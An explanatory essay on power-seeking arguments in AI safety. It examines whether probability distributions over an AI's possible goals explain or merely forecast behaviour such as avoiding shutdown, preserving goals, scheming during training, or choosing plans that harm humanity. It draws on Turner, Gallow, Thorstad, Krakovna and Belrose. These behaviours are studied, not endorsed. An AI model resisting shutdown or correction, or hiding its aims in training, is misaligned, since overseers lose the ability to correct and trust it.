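# Whether an observer's uncertainty about an AI's goals can explain what the AI does

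## Goals, power and the probabilities placed on an AI's goals

In research on AI risk, a goal distribution assigns probabilities, or weights, to the goals an AI might have. Researchers use such distributions to argue that advanced AI systems will seek power. Because nobody can say with confidence what a future system will want, they take a large collection of possible goals, work out how an AI with each goal would best behave, and look for behaviour common to most of them. The usual example is staying switched on. An AI that is off can neither cure diseases nor make paperclips, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown whichever of those goals it has.

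These arguments mostly combine everything an AI cares about into one overall goal, though real systems may pursue several things at once, or nothing coherent enough to count as a goal. The arguments contain a puzzle that is easiest to see if we accept this simplification. An AI acts on its actual goal, meaning whatever it is pursuing, whether or not anyone knows what that is. The other goals in the collection are ones it might have had but doesn't. If the probabilities record only what a human observer doesn't know, they describe the observer's state of mind, and it is unclear how that could explain what the AI does.

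### Instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with many different final goals have reason to pursue the same means. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Later writers quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's statement of the claim. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) first defends a separate claim, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. For example, a very intelligent machine could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on one particular island. Bostrom offered three ways an outsider could still predict what such a machine would do. If the designers are competent, the outsider can look at the goal they meant to build in. If the system copies a human brain, the outsider can expect it, with some caution, to inherit human motives. An outsider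 who knows almost nothing about the machine's final goals can still ask what would be useful for most of the goals it could have.

The instrumental convergence thesis belongs to that last method. According to the thesis, attaining certain things would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's plainest example is survival. An agent with a goal that reaches into the future can usually do more to advance it by continuing to exist, even if it places no value on its own existence.

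The statement contains no probability distribution. "A wide range" describes how many goals there are, or how varied they are. Bostrom did not specify how likely each one is, or who assigns the weights. Yet the conclusion is about what agents are *likely* to do, and that requires weights of some kind. Suppose that a million conceivable goals favour gathering resources and ten do not, and that every AI anyone builds has one of the ten. Then the range is wide, but the behaviour never happens. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), a critic of the power-seeking argument, distinguishes two claims in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. The first is that certain things would help with a wide range of goals, and the second is that a wide range of agents would probably pursue those things. He regards the second as much harder to establish.

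### Rewards, values and POWER

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known attempt to state the thesis mathematically. It uses a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards.

In this model, a *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment, like a position on a chessboard. An *action* takes the AI from one state to the next, sometimes with an element of chance. A *policy* is a rule saying which action the AI takes in each state. A *reward function*, R, represents a goal by giving each state a number, with higher numbers for states that satisfy the goal better. The *discount rate*, γ (gamma), lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. A reward n steps away is multiplied by γⁿ, so at γ = 0.5 a reward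 three steps away counts an eighth as much as the same reward now. An AI with γ close to 0 pursues mainly the next reward, while one with γ close to 1 weights rewards in the distant future nearly as much as immediate ones.

A policy's value at a state is the sum of the discounted rewards it collects from that state onwards. A policy is *optimal* for a goal if no other policy achieves that goal better, and its value at state s is the *optimal value* of s, written V*(s). Turner and colleagues use optimal policies to represent highly intelligent agents, but they concede that the policies real systems learn are rarely optimal in complicated environments.

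Two measures then bring in the goal distribution. The *optimality probability* of an action is the share of the distribution for which that action is optimal. It answers a yes-or-no question for each goal (would the best policy take this action?) and adds up the weights of the goals that return a yes. The other measure concerns states. Turner and colleagues call it POWER, in capitals to keep it apart from the everyday word, and it expresses how well an optimal agent could do from a state, averaged over the distribution:

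POWER(s) = ((1−γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

For a single goal, V*(s) is the highest total reward that an AI with that goal could collect from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the AI is already there and can't control that part. E, the expected value, averages this difference over all goals, weighting each goal by its probability. The factor (1−γ)/γ stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. For example, an AI that will receive a reward of 1 at every step from the next one onwards has a total of γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1−γ), which the factor turns into exactly 1. In this vocabulary, an action seeks power when it leads to states with more POWER than the alternative would.

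Turner and colleagues illustrate the measure with a distribution in which each state's reward is an independent random number, equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. A dead end then has POWER 1/2, the average of one such number. A state from which the AI can choose to stay permanently in either of two states has POWER 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. Both figures depend on this distribution, because POWER is always defined relative to a distribution of rewards.

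### The fork example

The arithmetic is easy to check in a smaller case. An AI stands at a fork. Going left leads to outcome A, and going right leads to a junction where the AI picks outcome B or outcome C. All three outcomes are end states, which the AI never leaves once it arrives. There are three possible goals, one for each outcome, and each goal gives a reward of 1 in its own end state and 0 everywhere else. An observer who has no idea which goal the AI has gives each a credence (a degree of belief expressed as a probability) of 1/3.

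Going left is optimal for the goal of A. Going right is optimal for the goals of B and C, so its optimality probability is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3.

At A, an AI that wants A receives 1 now and 1 at every later step. POWER leaves out the current reward, so the total is γ/(1−γ), which the scaling factor turns into 1. An AI that wants B or C is stuck at A and receives nothing, so it scores 0. At the junction, an AI that wants B or C can move to its goal on the next step and stay there, which also gives a score of 1. An AI that wants A can no longer reach it from the junction, so it scores 0.

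| The AI's goal | Best first move | Score at A | Score at the junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | left | 1 | 0 |
| B | right | 0 | 1 |
| C | right | 0 | 1 |
| Average, with credence 1/3 in each | right, with probability 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

So POWER is 1/3 at A and 2/3 at the junction for every discount rate between 0 and 1. Going right is both the power-seeking move and the best move under most of the goals.

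The two measures agree here because the example makes each goal worth the same amount to the AI that has it. They can differ when the goals are worth different amounts. If reaching A carried a reward of 10 instead of 1, POWER at A would rise to 10/3 and exceed POWER at the junction, but going right would remain optimal with probability 2/3, since it would still be best for two of the three goals. Optimality probability depends on how often an action is best, not on how much better it is than the alternatives. Turner and colleagues give their own example of an environment in which seeking POWER is a detour for most reward functions.

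Suppose the AI at the fork wants A. It goes left, and would do so every time it was put back at the start. The observer's 2/3 probability that it would go right was reasonable given what the observer knew, but this AI has no inclination to go right. The junction's higher POWER is of no use to it, because nothing it wants lies beyond the junction.

### What the probabilities might describe

The three weights of 1/3 could stand for quite different facts about the world, and the arithmetic would look the same.

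The probabilities could be frequencies, meaning how often a training process yields each goal. If goal A has a probability of one third, a developer who trained the system 900 times would get about 300 AIs that want A. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider a distribution of this sort. They point out that training shapes the goals an agent learns, and they model the learned goal as a random draw from the goals that fit the agent's training rewards.

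The weights could also describe the AI's own uncertainty, such as uncertainty about the wishes of a person it serves. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models this with one human and one robot. The robot moves first and can either bypass the human's oversight and act at once or leave the human able to switch it off. If the human is at least somewhat rational and the robot is unsure what the human wants, the robot has a positive incentive to leave the switch alone. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds a human who communicates a preference to the robot. When that human's rationality is limited, the robot will keep its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. The probabilities in these models are inputs to the robot's decision. Changing them may change what the robot does, so they could help to explain its behavior.

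Finally, the weights could be an observer's credences about the AI's actual goal. This is the Bayesian reading of a goal distribution, after the school of statistics that treats probabilities as degrees of belief, and it is the reading that gives rise to the puzzle. Turner and colleagues introduce their distribution as "our prior beliefs about the agent's reward function". They have ordinary reasons for doubt in mind. Someone may know the environment in which a system will run without knowing the exact form of its rewards, or may want to reason about future systems whose details are still unknown. (They add that their theorems, which rest on symmetries in the environment, do not depend on this uncertainty.)

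Christian Tarsney, a philosopher who defends a limited version of the claim that power is a convergent goal, says explicitly in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) that "randomly generated" goals represent ignorance about what the agent wants, rather than a real process that assigns goals at random. Tarsney derives three conditions from this. Swapping the outcomes must leave the probabilities unchanged, because someone who knows nothing about the AI has no reason to favour one outcome over another. The distribution must not rule out any region of possible goals in advance. And it must give probability zero to an AI that is indifferent between all outcomes, on the ground that such a system hardly counts as an agent. In the fork, with A, B and C as the only outcomes, every distribution that meets these conditions gives a 2/3 chance of going right without any study of the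 AI, since each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite and two of the three lie to the right.

The observer's credences about an AI's goals are easily confused with the AI's own. Thorstad, restating Turner and colleagues' theorems, writes of "credences we might have about reward" and, a few lines later, of "the agent's credences about reward". The algebra is the same under both descriptions, but only the first fits the formula for POWER. In that formula, V*(s) is the best an AI could do if it aimed at one given goal, and the averaging over goals comes afterwards, so every AI in the average knows its own goal.

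The result at the fork changes if the AI itself is uncertain about its goal. Suppose it has credence 1/3 in each outcome being the one it ought to bring about, with no prospect of learning more. If it goes left, it has a one in three chance of success. If it goes right, it has to guess between B and C, so its chance is again one in three. The junction therefore gives it no advantage unless it expects to learn more before choosing between B and C. The 2/3 in the original example depends on the AI knowing its goal, and on the Bayesian reading only an outside observer is uncertain about what that goal is.

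## The view that the probabilities are a forecast by people who do not know the goal

One answer to the puzzle is that the probabilities do describe an observer's state of mind, and that this is not a problem. On this view, the goal distribution only has to help people forecast what an AI will do, because they have to decide how to test and contain it before they know what it wants.

Turner and colleagues use a probability distribution to represent prior beliefs about an agent's reward function, then ask "what behavior should we expect from its optimal policies?" Tarsney similarly describes instrumental convergence as the idea that someone who knows nothing about an agent's final goals could still make some non-trivial predictions about the agent, provided it is minimally rational in its choice of means.

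The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow states this view most explicitly. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), he spreads probabilities over the desires that a superintelligent agent named Sia might have, and tells the reader to "think of this as our probability distribution over Sia's desires". He concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis is mostly false, so treating the distribution as a forecast doesn't commit anyone to an alarming prediction.

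### Gallow's model

Gallow represents Sia's desires by a function D, which gives each possible world W a number D(W). The number is higher the better W satisfies Sia's desires. A world here is a way that everything could turn out, as far as Sia can tell. The set of all such functions is the space of possible desires.

Sia may not know exactly what an act will lead to. For each act A, Sia has a probability P_A(W) that world W will come about if it performs A. The expected utility of A is the average score of the worlds it might lead to, weighted by these probabilities:

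EU(A) = Σ D(W) · P_A(W)

Sia picks the act with the highest expected utility. It calculates this using P_A, which represents its uncertainty about what its acts will bring about. The goal distribution represents the observers' uncertainty about which function D is Sia's, and it does not affect Sia's choice.

Gallow first proves that desires alone could favour almost anything. If two acts, A and B, have different expected consequences, some set of worlds must be more probable under A than under B. If Sia's desires give those worlds a score of 1 and all others 0, A has the higher expected utility. Swapping the scores makes B better. Any other pair of unequal numbers would also work, so infinitely many desires favour A and infinitely many favour B. For example, if Sia's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to hoard resources would delay the delivery.

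A forecast therefore needs probabilities as well as possibilities. Gallow grants, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence whose desires nobody designed is like a random draw from the space of possible desires, and he imposes three main conditions on the draw:

- The observers expect the same score, μ, for every world.
- A world's score is as likely to exceed μ by a given amount as to fall short of it by that amount.
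- Learning the scores of some worlds tells the observers nothing about the scores of others.

He then asks whether Sia would choose a given act from a menu of n acts with a probability above 1/n. This threshold is low, since 11% is enough when the menu has ten acts.

When there are only two acts to choose from, each has a probability of one half, whatever the acts are. This is because every desire function has a mirror image, in which each score above μ is moved the same distance below it, and vice versa. The conditions make the mirror image exactly as probable as the original, and it always favours the other act. So no act in a one-off decision can have a probability above one half, because it must beat all of its rivals to be chosen, and it beats any particular rival only half the time.

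### Three biases and four missing ones

With three or more acts, some can be likelier than others. Gallow finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance, assuming that the scores follow a bell curve with the same spread for every world and that worlds include the fact of which act Sia chose. An act with a certain result takes its expected utility from a single world, and that world's score may be very high or very low. An act with many possible results averages over many scores, so its expected utility tends to land near the middle. The highest of several numbers is more likely to come from the source that varies most. (So is the lowest, and a predictable act is also more likely to be Sia's worst option.)

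The effect is modest. One of Gallow's examples has three acts, with probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%. These figures follow if the first act has one certain outcome, the second has two equally likely outcomes and the third has four. Each act would have a one-third chance if all three were equally predictable, so certainty about the outcome adds less than five percentage points.

Another bias favours keeping one's desires. Suppose Sia can either keep its desires and then choose between prizes a and b, or accept new desires that will make it choose a. Changing leads to one particular world, while keeping leads to whichever of two other worlds Sia's present desires rank higher. The better of those two will usually outrank the third, and if all the scores follow the same distribution, keeping is the better choice two times in three. The decision has the same structure as the fork, with changing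 desires in place of going left. Gallow claims only that keeping is more than 50% likely here and that the mechanism should carry over to many other decisions. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) doubt even this, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

The last bias, which can be large, is towards choices that allow more choices later. Gallow imagines a game in which Sia sees one prize a day and must either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are ten equally promising prizes and Sia can't leave empty-handed, the first prize has a one in ten chance of being Sia's favourite, so Sia waits on the first day with a probability of 90%. At the fork, Gallow's three conditions put the probability of going right between 1/2 and 3/4. It is exactly 2/3 if the scores of A, B and C follow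 the same distribution.

Bostrom's list of things that most agents would pursue also includes survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. Gallow finds no general bias towards any of these. If anything, Sia would leave more to chance by improving its own mind, because it can't foresee what its improved self would choose. A bias towards having later choices is also not the same as a bias towards staying alive. Gallow imagines a repeated offer: Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same offer again. Only one plan begins with the safe option, while many begin with Russian roulette. If Sia settles on a complete plan at the start and is equally likely to choose any of them, it will probably play.

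Gallow also warns that one outcome can be more likely than another without being likely. A person asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either. The biases can conflict, because a plan with many later choices is often less predictable. In an online discussion of the work, Gallow said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in the case under debate. His article gives no overall probability that a superintelligence would seek power, because he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to the decisions it might face.

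### Forecasting without explaining

Forecasts are useful because developers have to make safety decisions before they know the AI's goal. Suppose a developer at the fork can put a barrier across the right-hand path for $10,000, and the AI would do $60,000 of damage if it went right. With a credence of 2/3 that it will, the expected damage is $40,000, so the barrier is worth buying, as it would be at any credence above 1/6. If the AI turns out to want A, the developer has wasted $10,000, but the purchase was reasonable given what the developer knew. The calculation doesn't explain why the AI would go right, but the developer doesn't need an explanation to make this decision.

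A commenter on the essay *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) offered a medical comparison. Growth and blurred edges make a mole more worrying, and they are reason enough to have it checked before anyone knows whether it is cancerous.

The best-known example of confident prediction without detailed understanding comes from chess. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) uses it to answer the objection that superintelligent systems would be inherently unpredictable. A person playing against a chess program with enormous computing power can't predict its next move, because it plays so much better than they do. For the same reason, they can be very confident that they will lose. The paper suggests that a very capable AI would be similar. Observers might not understand its particular plans, but they could still expect it to preserve itself and its goals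 and to gather resources.

The example shows that someone can forecast an outcome without knowing the details of a plan. But the person at the chessboard knows that the program's goal is to win and is uncertain only about its moves, while the observer at the fork doesn't know the goal. If the program's makers might have designed it to lose, its skill would no longer be enough to predict the winner. The forecast would also depend on how probable it was that they had done so, and the chess example doesn't show where that probability should come from.

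### Does ignorance justify any particular forecast?

Such probabilities traditionally come from the principle of indifference, which says that possibilities should get the same probability if there is no reason to favour any of them. The observer at the fork used it to assign 1/3 to each goal, and so 2/3 to going right. But the observer could instead have considered just two possibilities, that the AI wants something on the left or that it wants something on the right. Indifference between those two gives a probability of 1/2 for going right.

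*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* makes the same point with Bertrand's paradox, a classic problem in probability. The problem is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle (a straight line joining two points on the circle) is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The answer is 1/3 if both endpoints are chosen at random, 1/2 if the chord is drawn at a right angle to a radius through a random point on that radius, and 1/4 if the chord's midpoint is chosen at random from the area inside the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how the chord is produced, and the essay argues that the same is true of a "random" AI goal.

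*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) makes this objection most forcefully. It criticizes an argument about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training to hide its real aims. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith had argued that a very wide range of goals could motivate a schemer, while a system that earns high reward without scheming needs fairly specific goals. On his argument, there are in this sense "more" schemers, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

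Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. They describe a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of complete addition tables that get those 992 answers right has more than 430 million digits. The share of these tables that gets even half of the other problems right is too small for standard mathematical software to compute. If training produced one of these tables at random, the network would almost certainly fail on new problems, but networks trained this way do generalise. So training doesn't make everything that fits the data equally likely, and Belrose and Pope see no reason to think it makes all goals equally likely.

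Defenders of counting replied in the discussion below the essay that it had counted the wrong things. Training adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and many different settings of the parameters can produce the same behaviour. Simple patterns correspond to more settings than complicated ones, so a count of settings predicts that networks *will* generalise. This reply answers the arithmetic example, but it relies on simplicity, and one critic asked what counting still adds if simplicity determines how much weight each possibility gets. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, yet a guess close to 60% is very safe.

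A defender answered that under any reasonable weighting, most goals still differ from what humans want. The critic pointed to an experiment with a video game in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. An agent trained on it learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. When the coin was placed at random in just a couple of percent of the training episodes, the agent learned to seek it, although countless strange goals would also have fitted the amended training. In this case, the small change to the training data was a better guide to what the agent would learn than the number of alternative goals.

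The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed limiting the principle so that, when one thing explains another, indifference applies only to the explanation. This would settle the disagreement at the fork. The AI's goal explains its direction, so the observer should be indifferent between the three goals, which gives 2/3. Belrose and Pope reject Huemer's proposal and argue that it wouldn't save the counting argument anyway. In their view, an AI's behaviour comes first, and a "goal" is a label that people attach to patterns in it. If so, goals don't explain the behaviour, and Huemer's rule doesn't apply to them. That is a substantial claim about how AI systems work, and someone who accepts that the AI at the fork is pursuing A, B or C has no reason to make it.

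Gallow's distribution isn't neutral either. His third condition makes the scores of different worlds independent, even when the worlds differ by only a grain of sand. An agent that wants paperclips would give two such worlds the same score, and not knowing what an agent wants is no reason to expect otherwise. Tarsney doesn't assume independence because he thinks ignorance of an agent's goals doesn't clearly justify it. But he does require the probabilities to stay the same when the outcomes are swapped. This is still a form of indifference, so his forecasts depend on how someone lists the outcomes.

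Gallow answered objections to his distribution by asking which one he should use instead. Anyone who says that an AI would probably seek power, or probably wouldn't, is already relying on some weights. A commenter on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* illustrated this with a bet that pays a billion dollars if superintelligent AI doesn't kill everyone and costs one cent if it does. The bet takes place in a separate reality so that the winner can collect. Accepting it reveals something about one's probabilities. The essay's author agreed that their willingness to bet implied some distribution, and that counting arguments provide some evidence, though weaker evidence the less they reflect how developers actually train AI systems.

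Belrose and Pope make a forecast too. They end with a credence of perhaps 0.1% or less that scheming will emerge spontaneously, and Belrose later explained that "no evidence" in their title can mean a negligible amount. They disagree with Carlsmith about what information should set the probabilities, and their argument is the stronger one, because knowing how training works is a sounder basis for a forecast than counting goals. But their criticism doesn't show that people don't need forecasts, and some decisions don't require a precise one. The developer at the fork should buy the barrier whether the probability of going right is 1/2 or 2/3. If it were 0.1%, the expected damage would be only $60, too little to justify buying the barrier.

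### What the forecaster concedes

Suppose the AI turns right because it wants B. The developer's forecast of 2/3 would have been the same if the AI had wanted C, although the AI would have turned right for a different reason. Telling the developer beforehand that the AI wanted B would have raised the forecast to 1 without changing the AI.

A forecaster can accept all of this, because they claim only to predict what the AI would do, not to know why. But Thorstad questions the prediction too. He calls talk of how an agent would behave if its values were shuffled among the outcomes "motivationally inert", because it reveals little directly about how the agent will actually behave.

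## The objection that an AI acts on its own goal and on no other

Thorstad illustrates his objection with a small environment from Turner and colleagues. An AI can enter a room on its left, enter a room on its right, or shut itself down permanently. Each room has an entrance and two further states, and the AI can't leave a room after entering it. With the starting point and the shutdown state, that makes eight states. The AI's actual goal gives them the values (3, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1). The first row below shows these values, and the next two rows rearrange them.

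| Values | Shutdown | Start | Left room | Right room | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 3 | 0 | 0, 2, 2 | 0, 1, 1 | shut down |
| Rearranged | 1 | 0 | 0, 2, 2 | 0, 1, 3 | go right |
| Rearranged | 2 | 0 | 0, 3, 2 | 0, 1, 1 | go left |

With its actual values, the AI shuts itself down, because shutdown gives it 3 at every step and neither room ever gives more than 2. Each rearrangement swaps the shutdown state's 3 with a lower value from one of the rooms. An AI with the rearranged values would stay on if it were patient enough to spend a step at an entrance worth nothing. A patient AI would also stay on after any other swap that moved the 3 away from shutdown.

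Turner and colleagues prove that more rearrangements of this kind favour staying on than shutting down. But Thorstad points out that the AI maximises the values it has, so it shuts itself down no matter how many rearrangements favour staying on.

Thorstad adds a case in which the count changes even though nothing the AI cares about does. Suppose that developers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the AI can wander around but never leave. Each state is some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most rearrangements favour going there. Taken at face value, this would make AI safety easy, since developers would only have to tell their systems about Dreamland. He has more sympathy for the answer that a sophisticated AI would see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike, and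 would value them about as much as being switched off. But that answer relies on what the AI wants rather than on a count of rearrangements.

### Ignorance mistaken for a tendency

The objection is stronger on the Bayesian reading, where the goal distribution is an observer's credences. "This AI will probably seek power" then expresses the observer's uncertainty, even though it sounds like a description of the AI, in the way that "this glass is fragile" describes a glass. Learning the AI's goal would change the probability without changing the AI.

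The physicist E. T. Jaynes called confusing the two the mind projection fallacy. *Clearing Up Mysteries* (Jaynes, 1989) defines it as treating the products of one's own imagination as real properties of nature, or one's own ignorance as indecision on nature's part. He was thinking of a film projector, which makes marks on film look like objects moving across a screen. He mainly criticized quantum physics for this fallacy, complaining that teachers had explained the uncertainty principle to him by arguing that a particle has a high kinetic energy because its momentum is unknown.

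Someone commits the fallacy at the fork if they conclude from the figure of 2/3 that the AI is mostly inclined to go right, or that the junction's higher POWER attracts it. Turner and colleagues don't make this mistake when they use prior beliefs to forecast behaviour. Someone would make it if they watched an AI avoid shutdown and said that it did so *because* most goals favour avoiding shutdown, when all they had was a distribution describing their own uncertainty.

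### Evidence that is not a cause

Jaynes still thought such probabilities were useful, and that physicists had made some problems needlessly hard by refusing to use them. One of his examples shows how a fact can be good evidence about an object's motion without affecting that motion.

In the example, sugar spreads through water from where there is more of it to where there is less, although nothing drives the individual molecules in that direction. In a very dilute solution, each sugar molecule constantly collides with water molecules but almost never meets another sugar molecule. The collisions knock it to the left as often as to the right, even when there is more sugar on one side.

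Jaynes resolved this by asking where a molecule has probably come from. Suppose there are 300 sugar molecules in the left half of a glass and 100 in the right half, and that one in ten of each group crosses the middle in the next minute. Thirty molecules cross to the right and ten to the left, so someone who picks out one of these forty should think it three times as likely to have crossed to the right as to the left. The difference in concentration didn't push any of the forty, but it is good evidence about which way each one went. Jaynes calculated that the predicted overall flow would be highly reliable for the roughly 10¹⁶ molecules in a realistic case.

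Facts about other possible goals could be evidence in the same way. They don't cause the AI's actions, but they may help someone judge which goal it has. Their lack of causal influence is therefore no objection to using the distribution of possible goals in a forecast. Thorstad says only that rearranged values reveal little *directly*.

The prediction about the glass is reliable because it draws on information about the 300 molecules and the 100 molecules actually in it. The weights of 1/3 at the fork may rest only on the principle of indifference. Jaynes would accept them as probabilities, since for him a probability always represents a state of knowledge. But they contain no information about how often training produces each goal, which the forecaster still needs. An observer therefore has much less reason to rely on them than Jaynes had to rely on the concentration of sugar.

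Any such forecast also becomes obsolete once better information arrives. Jaynes (1990), in *Probability Theory as Logic*, imagined an experiment with ten trials, in which the probability of at least eight successes is 0.46. If the first six trials produce only three successes, eight is impossible, and the 0.46 no longer matters. Similarly, an observer who learns that the AI wants A no longer needs the 2/3.

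### Reasoning from the space of plans

Some writers on AI risk try to do without a distribution over an AI's goals by asking which plans would work. In a 2023 essay, Rob Bensinger imagined picking a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write down, weighted by length, knowing only that it would achieve some very ambitious technological goal. His example was fast-running whole-brain emulation, the running of a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. Bensinger expected that carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone. He concluded that the danger lies in the task itself rather than in some special feature of the agent that performs it. Zack M. Davis summarised the idea by calling instrumental convergence a fact about the space of possible plans, not about AI psychology.

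If they are right, the puzzle about the observer's uncertainty doesn't arise, because the AI's goal isn't part of their argument. Alex Turner, the POWER theorems' first author, disagrees. In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* (2026), he uses "AI psychology" to mean anything that affects how an AI computes its next action, including its goals and how it searches for plans. He first points out that Bensinger's claim is about what most successful *plans* involve, whereas instrumental convergence is about what most *goals* favour. He calls what Bensinger describes "success-conditioned convergence" and argues that it depends on AI psychology too.

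Turner distinguishes what depends on the world from what depends on the AI. He imagines standing in a hallway with apples behind a one-way door at one end and bananas behind a one-way door at the other. The doors make it impossible to have both, whatever he wants, but they don't determine which fruit he gets. Similarly, the world determines which plans would succeed and how much chance of success an AI gives up by insisting on a safe plan. Turner calls this loss the alignment tax, and whether the AI is willing to accept it depends on the AI.

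Suppose 1,000 plans might achieve some task and 990 of them would kill people. The best dangerous plan has a 90% chance of success, and the best safe one has an 80% chance. An AI that cares only about success picks the dangerous plan. An AI that rules out killing people picks the safe one and accepts a chance of success ten percentage points lower. Neither choice would change if there were 10 dangerous plans instead of 990, as long as the best one still had a 90% chance of success. The number of dangerous plans does matter if the AI picks at random, since with 990 of them it would choose a dangerous plan 99% of the time. Reasoning from a random plan therefore assumes something about how the AI chooses, and Turner says the same of Bensinger's weighting by length.

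Turner concedes that if a task can't be done safely, the danger lies in attempting it, whatever the AI is like. He also considers it a reasonable conjecture that training an AI hard for success would, by default, produce one that selects dangerous plans, largely because there are so many of them. But this conjecture is a claim about what training does to an AI, so relying on it doesn't avoid that subject.

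The best reply in the comments compares plans to the particles of a gas. Two equal containers are connected by an opening that someone closes with a sliding door. Very few arrangements of the particles put more than 55% of them on one side. Even with only 10,000 particles, that would be ten standard deviations from an equal split. According to the commenter, this is basically a sound first explanation of why a particular person who closes the door will fail to trap more than 55% on one side, even though that person could in principle have installed devices that track the particles and move the door at the right moments. In the same way, "most programs that would do this also kill humanity" might be a sound first explanation of why a particular AI killed humanity, even though someone could in principle have built a safer one.

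Turner partly disagreed. He argued that whatever proportion of possible programs is dangerous, the problem also depends on how people arrive at a particular one. The commenter accepted that the discussion hadn't settled whether AI resembles the gas, and said that settling it would take better arguments than the mere possibility that programs are selected in a safer way.

The gas example works because the person closing the door ignores where the particles are. If they took the positions into account, the number of arrangements would be a poor guide to the result. Developers do consider, to some extent, whether an AI's plans would hurt people, and they train against plans that would. They may do this badly, and the plans may be too complicated for them to judge. The comparison with gas holds to the extent that their efforts fail, and we can't learn how much they fail by counting plans.

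### Goals that the AI could easily have had

Thorstad allows that rearranged goals would matter on one reading. An AI that seeks shutdown might have that goal by luck, because a slightly different design or training environment could easily have given it a rearranged one. Most of the rearranged goals are better served by staying on, so developers who trained many such systems should expect many of them to avoid shutdown. On this reading, the distribution describes what training tends to produce, so using it to describe the world involves no mind projection.

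Thorstad doubts that intelligent agents could easily have had rearranged goals. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. He finds it implausible that, with different parents, genes and upbringing, he could easily have had the reversed values, −100 for helping and 1 for robbing. He grants that a few people may have had such values, but he doesn't think it is mere luck that he lacks them.

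Adding more crimes makes no real difference. Suppose he could also blackmail the lady, which he values at −150, or murder her, at −500. There are 24 ways to assign the four values to the four outcomes, and in 18 of them the best outcome is a crime. Nobody would infer that he had a three in four chance of growing up to be a criminal, because those 18 assignments neither affect his present motives nor helped form them. Thorstad thinks the same holds for a superintelligent AI that prefers shutdown to disempowering humanity, because it could reach that preference even if its training data and moral learning were far from perfect.

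The analogy is persuasive partly because people know from experience that human upbringing rarely produces someone who robs old ladies. Nobody has comparable experience of superintelligent systems, so Thorstad's confidence about them needs other support. The theorems can't settle the matter because, as he notes, Turner and colleagues' model doesn't represent training. Thorstad had made a related complaint, which he called designer neutrality, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). The theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build AI systems, so they show at most what would happen if those people exercised no judgement. *Instrumental Convergence?*, an early draft of Gallow's argument, mentions the fair concern that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to perform that task than to want any of countless other things, but sets it aside.

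Krakovna and Kramar try to account for training by defining a training-compatible goal set, which contains every reward function for which the behaviour an AI learned in training would have been optimal. The set excludes goals that training would have exposed, but it keeps all those that differ only in situations the AI has never met. In the video game with the coin at the right-hand end of the level, for example, the set includes both getting the coin and reaching the end.

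They then place the AI in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. It receives the reward for shutdown only once. Some of the other states it can reach are *recurrent*, meaning that the AI can return to them and collect their rewards repeatedly. Suppose there are nine such states, the AI can move directly to any of them and stay there, and the discount rate is 0.9. Staying in one of them forever is then worth ten times its reward. If the AI's goal assigns a reward of 30 to shutdown and 2 to each of the nine states, shutting down is best, because staying in any one of the nine is worth only 20.

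Swapping the 30 with the 2 of one recurrent state makes shutdown worth 2 and staying in that state worth 300, so the AI carries on. The swap changes no reward in any state that the AI visited during training, so the new goal fits the training record as well as the old one. There are nine recurrent states to swap with, so there are nine goals that favour carrying on for each one that favours shutdown. With n recurrent states, the proportion of training-compatible goals that lead the AI to avoid shutdown is at least n/(n+1), or 90% in this case. If training is equally likely to pick any goal in the set, that proportion is also the probability that the AI will avoid shutdown.

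Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions openly and hope that later work will relax some of them:

- The AI learns a goal during training, and every goal in the set is equally likely to be the one it learns.
- There are finitely many states and actions, and no reward is negative.
- The AI gives enough weight to later rewards.
- The new situation is so different that the AI can't get from it to any state it visited in training.

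The model of shutdown also matters. In the fork example and in Thorstad's eight states, the agent receives an end state's reward at every step. Here it receives the reward for shutdown only once, so shutting down is the best choice only under a goal that gives it a very high reward.

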